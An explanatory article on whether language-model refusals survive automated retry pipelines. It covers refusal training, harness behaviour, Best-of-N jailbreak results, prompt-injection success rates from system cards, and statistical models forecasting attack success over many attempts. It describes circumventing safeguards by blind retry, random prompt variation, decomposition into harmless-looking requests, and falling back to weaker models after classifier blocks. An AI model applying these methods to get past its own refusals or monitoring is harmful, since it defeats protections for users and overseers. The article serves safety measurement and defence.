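# Do AI refusals hold up in automated generate, verify and retry pipelines?

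## How refusals are trained and what a retry pipeline does to them

A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines a request. The companies behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models to refuse help with, for example, weapons, fraud or malicious software. In the first years of these products, a refusal mostly reached a person, who then gave up or tried something else. Much software now calls models without a person reading each reply. A *pipeline* is a program that sends a request, automatically checks the reply, and sends another request if the check fails. Each request and its reply make up one *attempt*. How well refusals hold up in pipelines depends on how training changed the model and on what the program does with a refusal.

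### Training a model to decline

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes its reply by drawing tokens one at a time. Before refusal training, the model has already learned from a huge body of text, including a good deal about harmful subjects. Refusal training changes how likely the model is to write a given reply.

It usually starts with example pairs. Developers mix ordinary questions and good answers with harmful requests and refusals, and train the model to imitate the answers. This step is supervised fine-tuning. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper about models that refuse too much, gives the quantity that the training minimises:

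$$L = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $D$ is the whole training set, including both ordinary and refusal pairs, and $|D|$ is the number of pairs. In each pair, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the target reply. $P$ is the model's probability for the token $y_t$ given everything before it. Training lowers the loss $L$ by making the target replies more probable. After a harmful prompt, the target is a refusal, so refusals become more likely and other replies less likely. The harmful answer becomes unlikely, but nothing in the formula removes the model's ability to write it, so it can still appear when the model samples tokens at random.

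A training set with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough for a model to give safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts, according to earlier work cited in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*.

Reinforcement learning typically follows. In the preference-based version, people or other models compare two replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and further training pushes the main model towards replies that score well. For a harmful prompt, the preferred reply is the refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a variation that OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3. The example pairs included written reasoning about a safety policy, a second model with access to the policy discarded unsafe examples, and reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for refusing correctly.

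Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI call the outcome brittle because the training focuses on a prompt's apparent intent. They found that o3 fully answered one version of a technical question but refused another that sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a successor method, safe completions, which focuses on the output instead. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a mechanism that would produce similar behaviour: a model learns to refuse in response to linguistic cues that accompanied refusals in its training data, including some that are harmless in themselves. They study the harmless requests that such a model wrongly refuses, but a refusal that depends partly on wording is also a weak point in a pipeline, because a program can easily vary the wording.

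Changing the training method does not obviously fix this. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models of eight or nine billion parameters to refuse, using three methods: plain example pairs, examples with written reasoning, and preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. They wanted refusals that do not depend on a few fragile components inside the model, that do not reduce general ability, and that developers can correct with small edits. No method achieved all three.

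Most of this training also consists of single exchanges, with one prompt and one reply. The evidence is mixed on whether the habit carries over to longer exchanges. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) found that models that take both images and text, when aligned on single-turn data, looked very safe in static tests but failed badly in dynamic multi-turn exchanges. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eight models' single-turn refusal rates with the share of their multi-turn agent runs that ended in a refusal, using tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful jobs for agents. The two rates differed by only 0.063 on average, with four models refusing more in the multi-turn runs and four refusing more in the single-turn tests. The two evaluations were designed separately, so the comparison is only indicative, and a model may have done part of the work before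 the refusal that ended its run.

These results can be reconciled, because an opponent who adapts to each reply may weaken refusals much more than the number of turns does. An agent working through a fixed task takes many turns, but nobody is necessarily adapting to its replies. Developers now test single requests and multi-turn conversations separately, and the scores can diverge. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than Anthropic's other recent models, yet did about as well as its predecessor over multiple turns. Results also change between models. In the same month, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests in agentic settings more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

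### Refusals and blocks

Safeguards other than a trained refusal can also stop a request. OpenAI describes its safeguards against cyber abuse as layers that include refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run at system level, and offline detection of abuse. A classifier is a separate program that labels an exchange as acceptable or not. When it stops an exchange, the result is a *block*, which can happen even if the model would have answered.

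Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of developer documentation, uses the word "refusal" for both a classifier's block and the model's own refusal. A classifier's block arrives as a successful response with a machine-readable marker, which usually names a policy area such as cyber or biological harm. The model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text, so a program can't tell it from an answer without reading the text. Developers can partly solve this with OpenAI's Structured Outputs, a response format that makes a model's safety refusals detectable by program.

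Retrying after a block is routine and isn't evidence of bad intent. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless security or life-science work can set off the classifiers, and the company supports passing a declined request to another of its models. To disrupt circumvention at scale, it also bills for some requests that a classifier declines before any output. It does this in categories where it measures few false alarms, including biological harm. Every attempt also counts against the customer's rate limit. These charges and limits are trivial for a person with one question, but they start to matter when a program sends thousands of requests.

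### A refusal inside a loop

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a function that misreads dates. The model writes a patch, and the program that calls the model applies it and runs the project's tests. Two tests fail, so the program sends the error messages to the model in a new request. The model revises the patch, the tests pass, and the program stops.

The model is the *generator* in this arrangement, and the test suite is the *verifier*, which checks whether an output achieves the task. The *controller* is the code around both that determines what to ask next and when to give up. The maximum number of attempts it may make on one goal is the *attempt budget*, written N. (Software often counts retries instead, so three permitted retries make a budget of four.) Engineers call the whole system around the model a harness. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent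 Harnesses*, define it by what it controls: what the model sees, which tools it may call, when validation runs, how the system recovers from failures, and when it may stop.

If the model refuses, its reply contains no patch, so the tests fail just as they would after a bad patch. Unless the pipeline checks for refusals, the verifier reports a failure and the controller uses another attempt.

Published software works much like this. One example is Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models. In Inspect's documentation, *Fallbacks* uses "refusal" to mean a block by a classifier and describes it as "just another model output". The agent retries if its developer has set it to do so. Otherwise it stops, and the run typically scores zero, which looks the same as failing the task. A model's own refusal can be even less visible.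 UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes a basic agent loop in which a reply without a tool call normally triggers a standard message encouraging the model to continue, because a missing call is usually an oversight. A refusal in plain prose has no tool call either, so it would trigger the same message.

In a test unrelated to harm, Pan and colleagues ran an existing harness on 89 command-line tasks, using a model the harness had not been tuned for. In 21 runs, the controller kept going until time ran out even though the work had already passed the verifier. The controller required a second tool call to confirm completion, but in many runs the model wrote something like "DONE" instead, and the controller had no rule for ending a run on a text reply.

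A pipeline does not have to continue after a refusal. Inspect has an option that turns a block into an error and fails the run, and a developer can write a controller that stops at the first refusal. But whoever writes the controller decides this, and someone seeking a harmful result will not choose to stop.

Many harnesses do more than repeat the request. Pan and colleagues tested a module called "self-evolution" that, after every attempt that fails, partly succeeds or stalls, requires the agent to reflect on concrete signs of what went wrong before it plans the next. The second attempt must differ materially from the first in light of what happened. The default limit is five attempts, and a run that reaches it without success must be reported as incomplete. The module raised the share of solved tasks from 73.0% to 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and from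 44.4% to 52.8% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. A module that produced several different candidates and picked among them did worse than self-evolution, at 71.4% and 47.2%. These tasks are harmless, so the gains don't measure what happens to refusals. But a refusal would count as a failed attempt under the module's rule, and the agent would then reflect on it as it would on a failed test.

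### The same loop as a safeguard

The direction in which a loop pushes depends on its verifier. If the verifier accepts only safe outputs, retrying makes a system safer. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), had several model-based checkers vote on each output. If too few approved, the generator produced a fresh one, with no information about why the last had failed. Let $b$ be the share of bad outputs the generator produces, and $p_b$ and $p_g$ the chances that a bad and a good output get through the vote. The share of bad outputs among those that users finally see is then

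$$\frac{b\,p_b}{b\,p_b + (1-b)\,p_g}$$

which is lower than $b$ whenever the vote passes good outputs more readily than bad ones. With six checkers per output, wrong answers to a maths question under pressure from an insistent user fell from 62% to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked reply. In a second test, a customer-service bot's leaks of a secret password fell from 22% to 3.2%. These are two narrow tasks on old models. The paper also proves that failures can fall exponentially as spending rises, but only if some safe output wins more approval than any unsafe one, and Watts and Sokol concede that nobody can fully guarantee this when the possible outputs are so many.

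Feedback can do more than rejection alone. In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) translated the safety requirements of agent tasks into logical conditions that a solver can check, and returned the violated conditions to the agent for another try. Over three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 70.7% to 99.8% on their safety measure, while Qwen-7B, a much weaker model, rose only from 30.8% to 49.4%. When Claude revised its work without structured feedback, its score fell. A panel of three language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, produced the study's reference verdicts, so Claude helped set the standard for its own score.

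### What a loop can do next, and what it means to survive

A controller that continues after a refusal can make a *blind retry*, repeating the request without using anything learned from earlier attempts and relying on chance variation in the reply. It can also make a *guided retry*, revising its attempt based on how earlier ones failed, as the coding agent did with its error messages. Or it can use *decomposition*, splitting the task into several requests that each look harmless.

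A refusal can "survive" a retry pipeline in a narrow sense, meaning the model refused on a given attempt, or in a wide sense, meaning no attempt within the budget succeeded. Most refusal rates measure the narrow sense. The usual measure of the wide sense is the *attack success rate* at N attempts (ASR@N), which is the share of harmful requests in a test set for which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

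The success rate per attempt can be much lower than ASR@10, the share of requests that the model answers at least once in ten attempts. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests ten times each and refuses 950 of the 1,000 attempts, a refusal rate of 95%. If the 50 successes all come from five requests that the model answers every time, ASR@10 is 5%, and retrying gains an attacker nothing. If they come from 50 different requests, ASR@10 is 50%. Developers can reach a 95% refusal rate with a few refusal examples, but testing each request only once can't show which of these patterns produced it.

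Splitting a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests makes the count harder still. If the model answers them all, the goal succeeds without a refusal, and each exchange looks normal by itself. The budget and the success rate therefore have to apply to goals, and someone has to recognise which requests serve the same goal.

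## Repeating a refused request without learning from failure

In a blind retry, the controller uses the verifier's result only to decide whether to stop. It may resend the same words or change them at random, but it can't favour changes that seemed to help. It also has to start a new conversation each time, because leaving an earlier refusal in the context would change the request.

Blind retry can work because refusal training makes a harmful answer unlikely but not impossible. If a model answers a given request one time in a thousand, a program that asks 5,000 times will almost certainly get an answer, even though a person who asks once or twice will almost certainly be refused.

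### The Best-of-N experiment

The best-known test of blind retry is in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024). (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent.) The test used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. For each one, a program made random surface changes that left the text readable, sent the result to the model, and had GPT-4o judge whether the reply was harmful. It repeated this until a reply was judged harmful or it had made 10,000 attempts. Because even an accurate judge will make some mistakes over thousands of replies, the researchers reviewed every flagged reply by hand. They counted a reply as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if that information was incomplete.

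Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful reply to one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when asked once in plain words. With varied prompts, its attack success rate rose to 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% at 100 attempts and 89% at 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none of the requests when asked once, but about half of them within the full budget of attempts.

On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the requests that eventually succeeded did so within the first 100 attempts, compared with only 22% to 30% on the Gemini models. A limit of 100 attempts per request would therefore have prevented fewer than half of the successes on the Claude and GPT models.

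The researchers recorded a series of attempts for each request and resampled it 100 times to estimate what a typical run would achieve, rather than rerunning the whole experiment for each budget. They also switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same, so the Gemini figures describe the model's trained refusals without that filter.

Circuit breakers, a training method meant to cut off harmful output while the model is producing it, gave only partial protection. A Llama model trained this way still reached an ASR of 52%, compared with 94% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size. Similar random variation also worked on harmful requests presented as images or speech, although images were less effective than text. After 7,200 attempts, GPT-4o's ASR was 56% with images and 87% with text.

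Hughes and colleagues also ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took. The rankings were similar across most models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8 (1 would mean an identical order). Some requests are evidently harder to get answered whichever model receives them, so an attack success rate depends a good deal on which requests are in the test set.

### Chance in the reply and changes to the input

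Blind retry can help only if something differs between attempts. The input can change, which alters the probabilities of the tokens the model might produce, or the model can randomly choose different tokens. A setting called *temperature* controls how random this choice is. At 1, the model draws each token according to its probability, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one.

To separate the effect of repetition from that of varying the prompt, Hughes and colleagues compared 500 identical attempts at each request with 500 varied ones. At temperature 1, varied prompts succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often on the three models they highlighted. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, varied prompts succeeded on 24% of requests, 3.5 times the rate for plain repetition, which implies that plain repetition succeeded on about 7%. The model had answered none of the requests when asked once. At temperature 0, repeating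 the plain request 500 times gained almost nothing.

The reverse test used varied prompts at temperature 0. Over the full 10,000 attempts, removing randomness from the replies lowered the success rate by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. So varied prompts and random sampling can each produce successes without the other, and on most of these models varying the prompt mattered more.

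A likely reason is that resampling draws from the same probabilities each time. If the plain request has almost no chance of a harmful answer, 500 draws will probably all fail. A small change to the text can make that chance much higher, and a program that tries many random changes will sometimes find one that does. Hughes and colleagues similarly suggest that varying the input greatly widens the range of replies the model might give. An ordinary retry loop, written with no harmful purpose, often resends the same text, so it benefits only from randomness in the model's replies.

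That chance can still be large on a weakly trained model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. None succeeded when the model replied once to each. When it replied 100 times to each, one automated judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand found about 42%. A cruder check, which only looked for refusal phrases, gave 100%. They used their software's default temperature, so the result did not require unusual settings. They leave open how much of the rise came from harmful answers that training had made rare, and how much came from incoherent text wrongly scored as a success.

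### What a successful prompt is worth the second time

A prompt that has drawn a harmful reply once usually fails when it is resent. Hughes and colleagues resent successful prompts 100 times each and got harmful replies about 20% of the time across text, images and speech. For text alone the average was about 30%, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The random change had therefore made a harmful reply more likely, though often not the most likely result. The first success also depended on luck in sampling. At temperature 0, where sampling adds much less randomness, prompts that were sent again tended either to work nearly every time or to fail nearly every time.

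The researchers found no clear relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the requests. Models given lists of successful and unsuccessful prompts could not identify what distinguished the two. Blocking particular prompts after they succeed would therefore do little, because the next success will probably come from a different random variation.

This also affects how developers should check a fix. If a reported prompt works 20% of the time, a developer who resends it once has an 80% chance of seeing a refusal, even if nothing has changed. The developer would need 14 separate retests to have a 95% chance of seeing the prompt work at least once. An attacker doesn't need the prompt to work reliably, because once a program has saved a harmful answer, later refusals don't remove it.

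### When a hundred attempts are one attempt

If a program sends the same prompt 100 times to a fully deterministic system, it gets the same reply every time. If the first reply is a refusal, the other 99 requests add no information and no chance of success.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this fault in their own experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth*. One of the attacks used a fixed prompt for each request, and the model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. Its replies differed only through small numerical effects of processing many requests together. The researchers saw nothing wrong when they read the stored replies, because each one had really come from the model. They raised the temperature to 1 for every attack and reran all the experiments.

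As a check, they now recommend counting the distinct replies to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. After the repair, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main tests. A low value should prompt a closer look, but it doesn't always mean that the test is broken. A filter that blocks a request usually returns the same standard message each time, so identical replies may show that the filter is working.

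Llama 2-7B's replies varied even though the settings that Nguyen and colleagues list for it also include a fixed seed, which in principle could have produced 100 copies of one reply. Identical replies could not have raised the success rate from 0% for one reply to 50% for a hundred.

Attempts at a given request are *independent* if the result of one does not change the chance that another will succeed. They are normally independent when each is sampled in a new conversation, or when the program makes new random changes to the input each time. They stop being independent if a safeguard responds to repetition, for example by suspending an account after many blocked requests. Even when attempts are independent, different requests can have different chances of success, so a hundred refusals of one request are evidence that its chance is low but much weaker evidence about another request.

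A retry can also produce a new result from one part of a system and the same result from another. If a deterministic filter checks a fixed prompt before it reaches the model, the filter's decision is the same every time, even if the model's replies vary. That decision can change only if the prompt does. In some defences, the safety decision is part of the model's reply, so each retry samples it again.

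### Success by number of attempts in system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards give some results by number of attempts, mostly for *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email, hoping the agent will follow it. Resisting an injection differs from refusing a harmful request, because the user has asked for nothing harmful and the agent has to ignore a third party. The results are therefore indirect evidence about refusals, but they show how much a test with only one attempt can miss.

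VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. For Claude Opus 4.6, it reported no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical desktop, however, the reported success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them.

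Newer system cards use a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with UK AISI, its American counterpart and several developers. The benchmark replays attacks that people devised in public competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, report it. Because the attacks are fixed, this test is closer to blind retry than a test with an adaptive attacker is.

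| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Largest budget reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, attacks run by Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% (100 attempts) | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical desktop, no added safeguards | 17.8% | – | 78.6% (200 attempts) | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, replayed attacks | 3.1% | – | 20.0% (15 attempts) | Anthropic, July |
| Claude Opus 5, replayed attacks | 0.2% | – | 2.0% (15 attempts) | Anthropic, July |
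| Claude Opus 5, enlarged set of attacks | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% (15 attempts) | Anthropic, September |
| Claude Fable 5.1, enlarged set of attacks | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% (15 attempts) | Anthropic, September |

The tests differ too much for the table to rank the models. Claude Opus 5 appears twice, and its rate at 15 attempts more than doubled from July to September, after Gray Swan added scenarios and attacks. This happened even though only the September test used blocking classifiers. Comparisons within a row are more reliable. Between one attempt and 15, Fable 5.1's rate rose about tenfold and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose more than sixfold.

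The September card also reports a harsher test, in which Gray Swan trained an attacking program on the test scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. When the models operated a graphical desktop, the program succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5 with extended thinking. The two successes against Fable 5.1 came in two different scenarios out of 14, while the five against Opus 5 all came in one. Opus 5 therefore did worse by number of attempts but better by number of scenarios, and the numbers are too small to show which model is safer.

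A safeguard can also greatly reduce the share of attempts that succeed but barely reduce the number of scenarios where at least one does. In coding scenarios, an improved version of the attacking program succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. Adding probes, which inspect material for injected instructions before the model acts on it, cut that to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. Anthropic calls this attacker highly permissive, since real attackers don't usually know the target system so well and risk detection when they try repeatedly.

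The results also describe a whole system, which can include models other than the one named. When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5.1, the system could pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the harsher coding test, every success against Fable 5.1 came from the older model's replies, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly succeeded. A program that keeps retrying may therefore end up testing the weakest model that the system can call.

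### How far the 2024 figures still apply

Random variation remains effective against small open models. Without any added defence, Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR at 100 attempts of 89% on Llama-3.1-8B, 92% on Qwen2.5-7B and 62% on Gemma-2-9B. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), additional safety training cut the ASR at 7,200 attempts from 98% to 14% on Llama2-7B, and from 82% to 12% on Gemma2-2B. However, anyone who downloads an open model can keep retrying without a provider watching.

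The strongest commercial models seem much harder to break with attacks that don't adapt. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with fixed ways of disguising harmful requests. The confirmed success rate stayed at or below 0.2% over roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks in its tests came from attackers that rewrote their prompts in response to refusals instead of retrying blindly.

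AI4I's test differed from the 2024 experiment in scale and in the kinds of changes made to the prompt. Hughes and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, or 1.59 million attempts per model, about 30 times as many as AI4I made. Even at a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, a much higher share of requests could eventually succeed.

The September card has more direct evidence about harmful requests. In a test of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to extract information through conversation for 100 harmful queries and 100 ambiguous ones that could serve good or bad ends. It got useful information for two of the ambiguous queries and none of the harmful ones. A second company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and obtained nothing it judged an attacker could use as a weapon. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts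 per query for either test, so neither result can substitute for an ASR at 10,000 attempts. Still, a model with an ASR near Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 78% would be unlikely to do this well against a capable attacker.

The 2024 percentages are therefore a poor guide to the best deployed systems. The results for Fable 5.1 may also be out of date, because Anthropic released successors in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The effect of repetition is harder to dismiss, because even the low rates in the table rise with the number of attempts.

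Some of the missing evidence on refusals themselves may already exist. Before release, Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding prompts ten times each on Mythos 5.1, without the extra safeguards that may be present in deployment. The model refused 90.3% of the time, which leaves about 59 of the 610 runs without a refusal. The published average doesn't show whether those runs came from a handful of prompts or from nearly all 61. A count of the prompts that the model refused all ten times would show how widely they were spread.

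## How success grows with the number of attempts

Suppose that each attempt at a harmful request succeeds with probability $p$, and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

When $p$ is small, $(1-p)^N$ is close to $e^{-pN}$, so the chance of success depends almost entirely on $pN$. It passes 50% after about $0.7/p$ attempts and 95% after about $3/p$. If a model answers a request 1% of the time, an attacker needs 69 attempts to pass 50% and 299 to pass 95%. If $p$ is ten times smaller, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts.

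ASR@N covers a whole test set, and $p$ differs from one request to the next. For $K$ requests with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_K$, the expected value is

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)^N$$

Putting the average $p$ into the formula for a single request overestimates the overall success rate for any $N$ above 1, unless all the requests have the same $p$. Easy requests succeed early, so further attempts at them add nothing to the count, and the requests that remain are mostly hard.

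Prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 shows how large this error can be. If every attack had the same 4.7% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the success rate within a hundred attempts would be 99%, but the reported rate is 63.0%.

### Why many exponentials can look like a power law

For one request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, because each new attempt multiplies it by the same factor, $1-p$. Over a whole test set, the share of requests with no success after $N$ attempts (the *surviving share*, $1-\text{ASR@}N$) often falls much more slowly. It is roughly proportional to $N^{-a}$ for some exponent $a$ (a *power law*), so every tenfold increase in $N$ divides it by about the same number.

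A made-up test set shows how each request can follow an exponential while the whole set follows a power law. Half of its requests have a $p$ of 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, a sixteenth have 0.01%, and the last sixteenth have 0.001%. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded is 65% after 10 attempts at each, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. This share roughly halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. The decline is this slow because, by the time one group of requests has almost all succeeded, the next harder group makes up the largest part of what remains.

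Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved the general condition. For large $N$, the surviving share falls as $N^{-a}$ if the density of $p$ across requests is proportional to $p^{a-1}$ near zero. Under mild assumptions the reverse also holds, so a power law in the results implies that kind of density. The smaller $a$ is, the more requests have a tiny $p$, and the more slowly the surviving share falls. (The papers on this subject usually plot $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)$ instead of the surviving share. The two are almost equal once ASR@N is near 100%.)

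Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the data from the Best-of-N experiment and on small open models' attempts at 128 maths problems. The failure rate on each individual request or problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, and most models had the required excess of very small success probabilities. Llama 3 8B was an exception. It answered all 159 harmful requests within the attempt budget, so it had no group of extremely hard requests, and the share of requests still unanswered fell faster than any power law.

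Nobody has shown why success probabilities are spread this way. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a range of difficulty, and that researchers are more interested in results that follow a power law. If so, the exponent partly reflects the choice of test set and is not a fixed property of a model.

### The Beta model

To forecast ASR@N, one has to assume something about how $p$ varies. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They call their method SABER. The density is

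$$f(p)=\frac{p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)},\qquad B(a,b)=\frac{\Gamma(a)\,\Gamma(b)}{\Gamma(a+b)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The average of $p$ is $a/(a+b)$, which is also ASR@1.

The surviving share is the average of $(1-p)^N$ over this distribution. Multiplying the density by $(1-p)^N$ only raises the exponent of $(1-p)$ from $b-1$ to $b+N-1$, so the integral is another Beta function:

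$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp=\frac{B(a,b+N)}{B(a,b)}=\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(a+b+N)}$$

For large $N$ the last fraction approaches $N^{-a}$, which gives

$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a}$$

The speed of growth at large $N$ depends only on $a$. This agrees with the condition that Schaeffer and colleagues proved, because a Beta density is proportional to $p^{a-1}$ near $p = 0$.

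The table uses $a=0.4$ and $b=4$, values from Feng and colleagues' simulations. It compares the exact result with the result for a test set in which every request has the same $p$ of 9%.

| Attempts | ASR@N if $p$ follows Beta(0.4, 4) | ASR@N if every $p$ is 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | practically 100% |

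Both test sets have an ASR of 9% after one attempt, but reaching 95% takes about 6,600 attempts per request with the Beta distribution and only 32 when every $p$ is 9%. The approximate formula already works well at 100 attempts, where it gives 73%, but is useless at one attempt because it gives a negative number.

The last column also describes an attacker who doesn't care which harmful request succeeds. If a program picks a new request at random for each attempt, every attempt has the average 9% chance of success, however unevenly $p$ is spread. After 100 attempts, the program will almost certainly have at least one harmful answer. The spread in $p$ therefore slows down only an attacker who wants a particular answer.

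Under the same model, if $n$ attempts at a request have all failed, the next one succeeds with probability $a/(a+b+n)$. In the example, that is 9% on the first attempt, 0.4% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. The probability falls because a long run of failures makes it more likely that the request is one of the hard ones, not because the request itself has changed.

### Forecasting from 100 attempts to 1,000

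The version of SABER that usually worked best starts from a measured success rate at a small budget $n$ and uses the model only for the growth after that:

$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

In the example, 26% of requests survive 100 attempts. Increasing the number of attempts to 1,000 multiplies that share by $(1/10)^{0.4}$, or about 0.4, so between 10% and 11% should survive.

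Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests, using every combination of three attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. They ran 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true curves, then used the method to predict ASR@1,000 from only 100 attempts per request. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

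The baseline treats each request's observed success rate as its true $p$. If a hard request fails all 100 attempts, the baseline predicts that it will never succeed. This made its forecasts too low. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the true ASR@1,000 with one of the judges was 92.6%. The baseline predicted 77.2% and SABER predicted 89.4%.

Success at one attempt can also be misleading when comparing attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes succeeded less often than a trained attack at one attempt, but more often by 15 attempts. The fitted values of $a$ were 0.37 for the random changes and 0.16 for the trained attack, so the first curve should keep pulling ahead. (One passage in the paper says that a small $a$ makes risk grow faster, but its own formula implies the opposite.)

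The formula can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given ASR. In three cases with a 95% target, the predictions from 200 attempts per request were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. A developer could publish the estimated number of attempts alongside ASR@1, and it would be easier to compare with an attacker's likely budget.

In simulations with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated $a$ most precisely by making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Existing test sets such as HarmBench have far fewer requests, so testers using the same total have to make more attempts at each one.

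The Beta assumption doesn't always hold. It passed a statistical test in nine of the 12 combinations, and the rest had borderline results or too many requests that succeeded almost always or almost never. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with a combined attack, where one group of requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others succeeded rarely. They had to add a group with a $p$ of exactly zero, but still concluded that the assumed mixture was the weak part of the method. Feng and colleagues also left out the most expensive frontier models because of their cost.

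### The dispute over the shape of the curve

A Beta distribution produces a power law at large $N$ by construction, so fitting one can't show whether real attacks follow a power law. Researchers disagree about whether they do, and the disagreement matters most for extrapolations far beyond the measured range.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve $-\log(\text{ASR@}N)=cN^{-d}$ to the first 1,000 attempts and extended it, without assuming how $p$ is distributed. The forecasts for 7,200 attempts had errors of 6.3% for image attacks and 2.5% for speech attacks. They were consistently too low for the models that ended up with higher success rates.

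Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack changes the type of growth. They start from the request with the best protection. Let $e^{-\lambda}$ be the highest probability of a safe reply that any request can have. If requests are spread in a regular way just below that limit, then for large $N$

$$1-\text{ASR@}N\approx C\,N^{-a}\,e^{-\lambda N}$$

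If the chance of a harmful reply gets arbitrarily close to zero for some requests, $\lambda$ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the best-protected request has some minimum chance of a harmful reply, $\lambda$ is above zero and the exponential eventually dominates. With a minimum chance of 1%, for example, the exponential factor is about 0.37 at 100 attempts and less than 0.0001 at 1,000.

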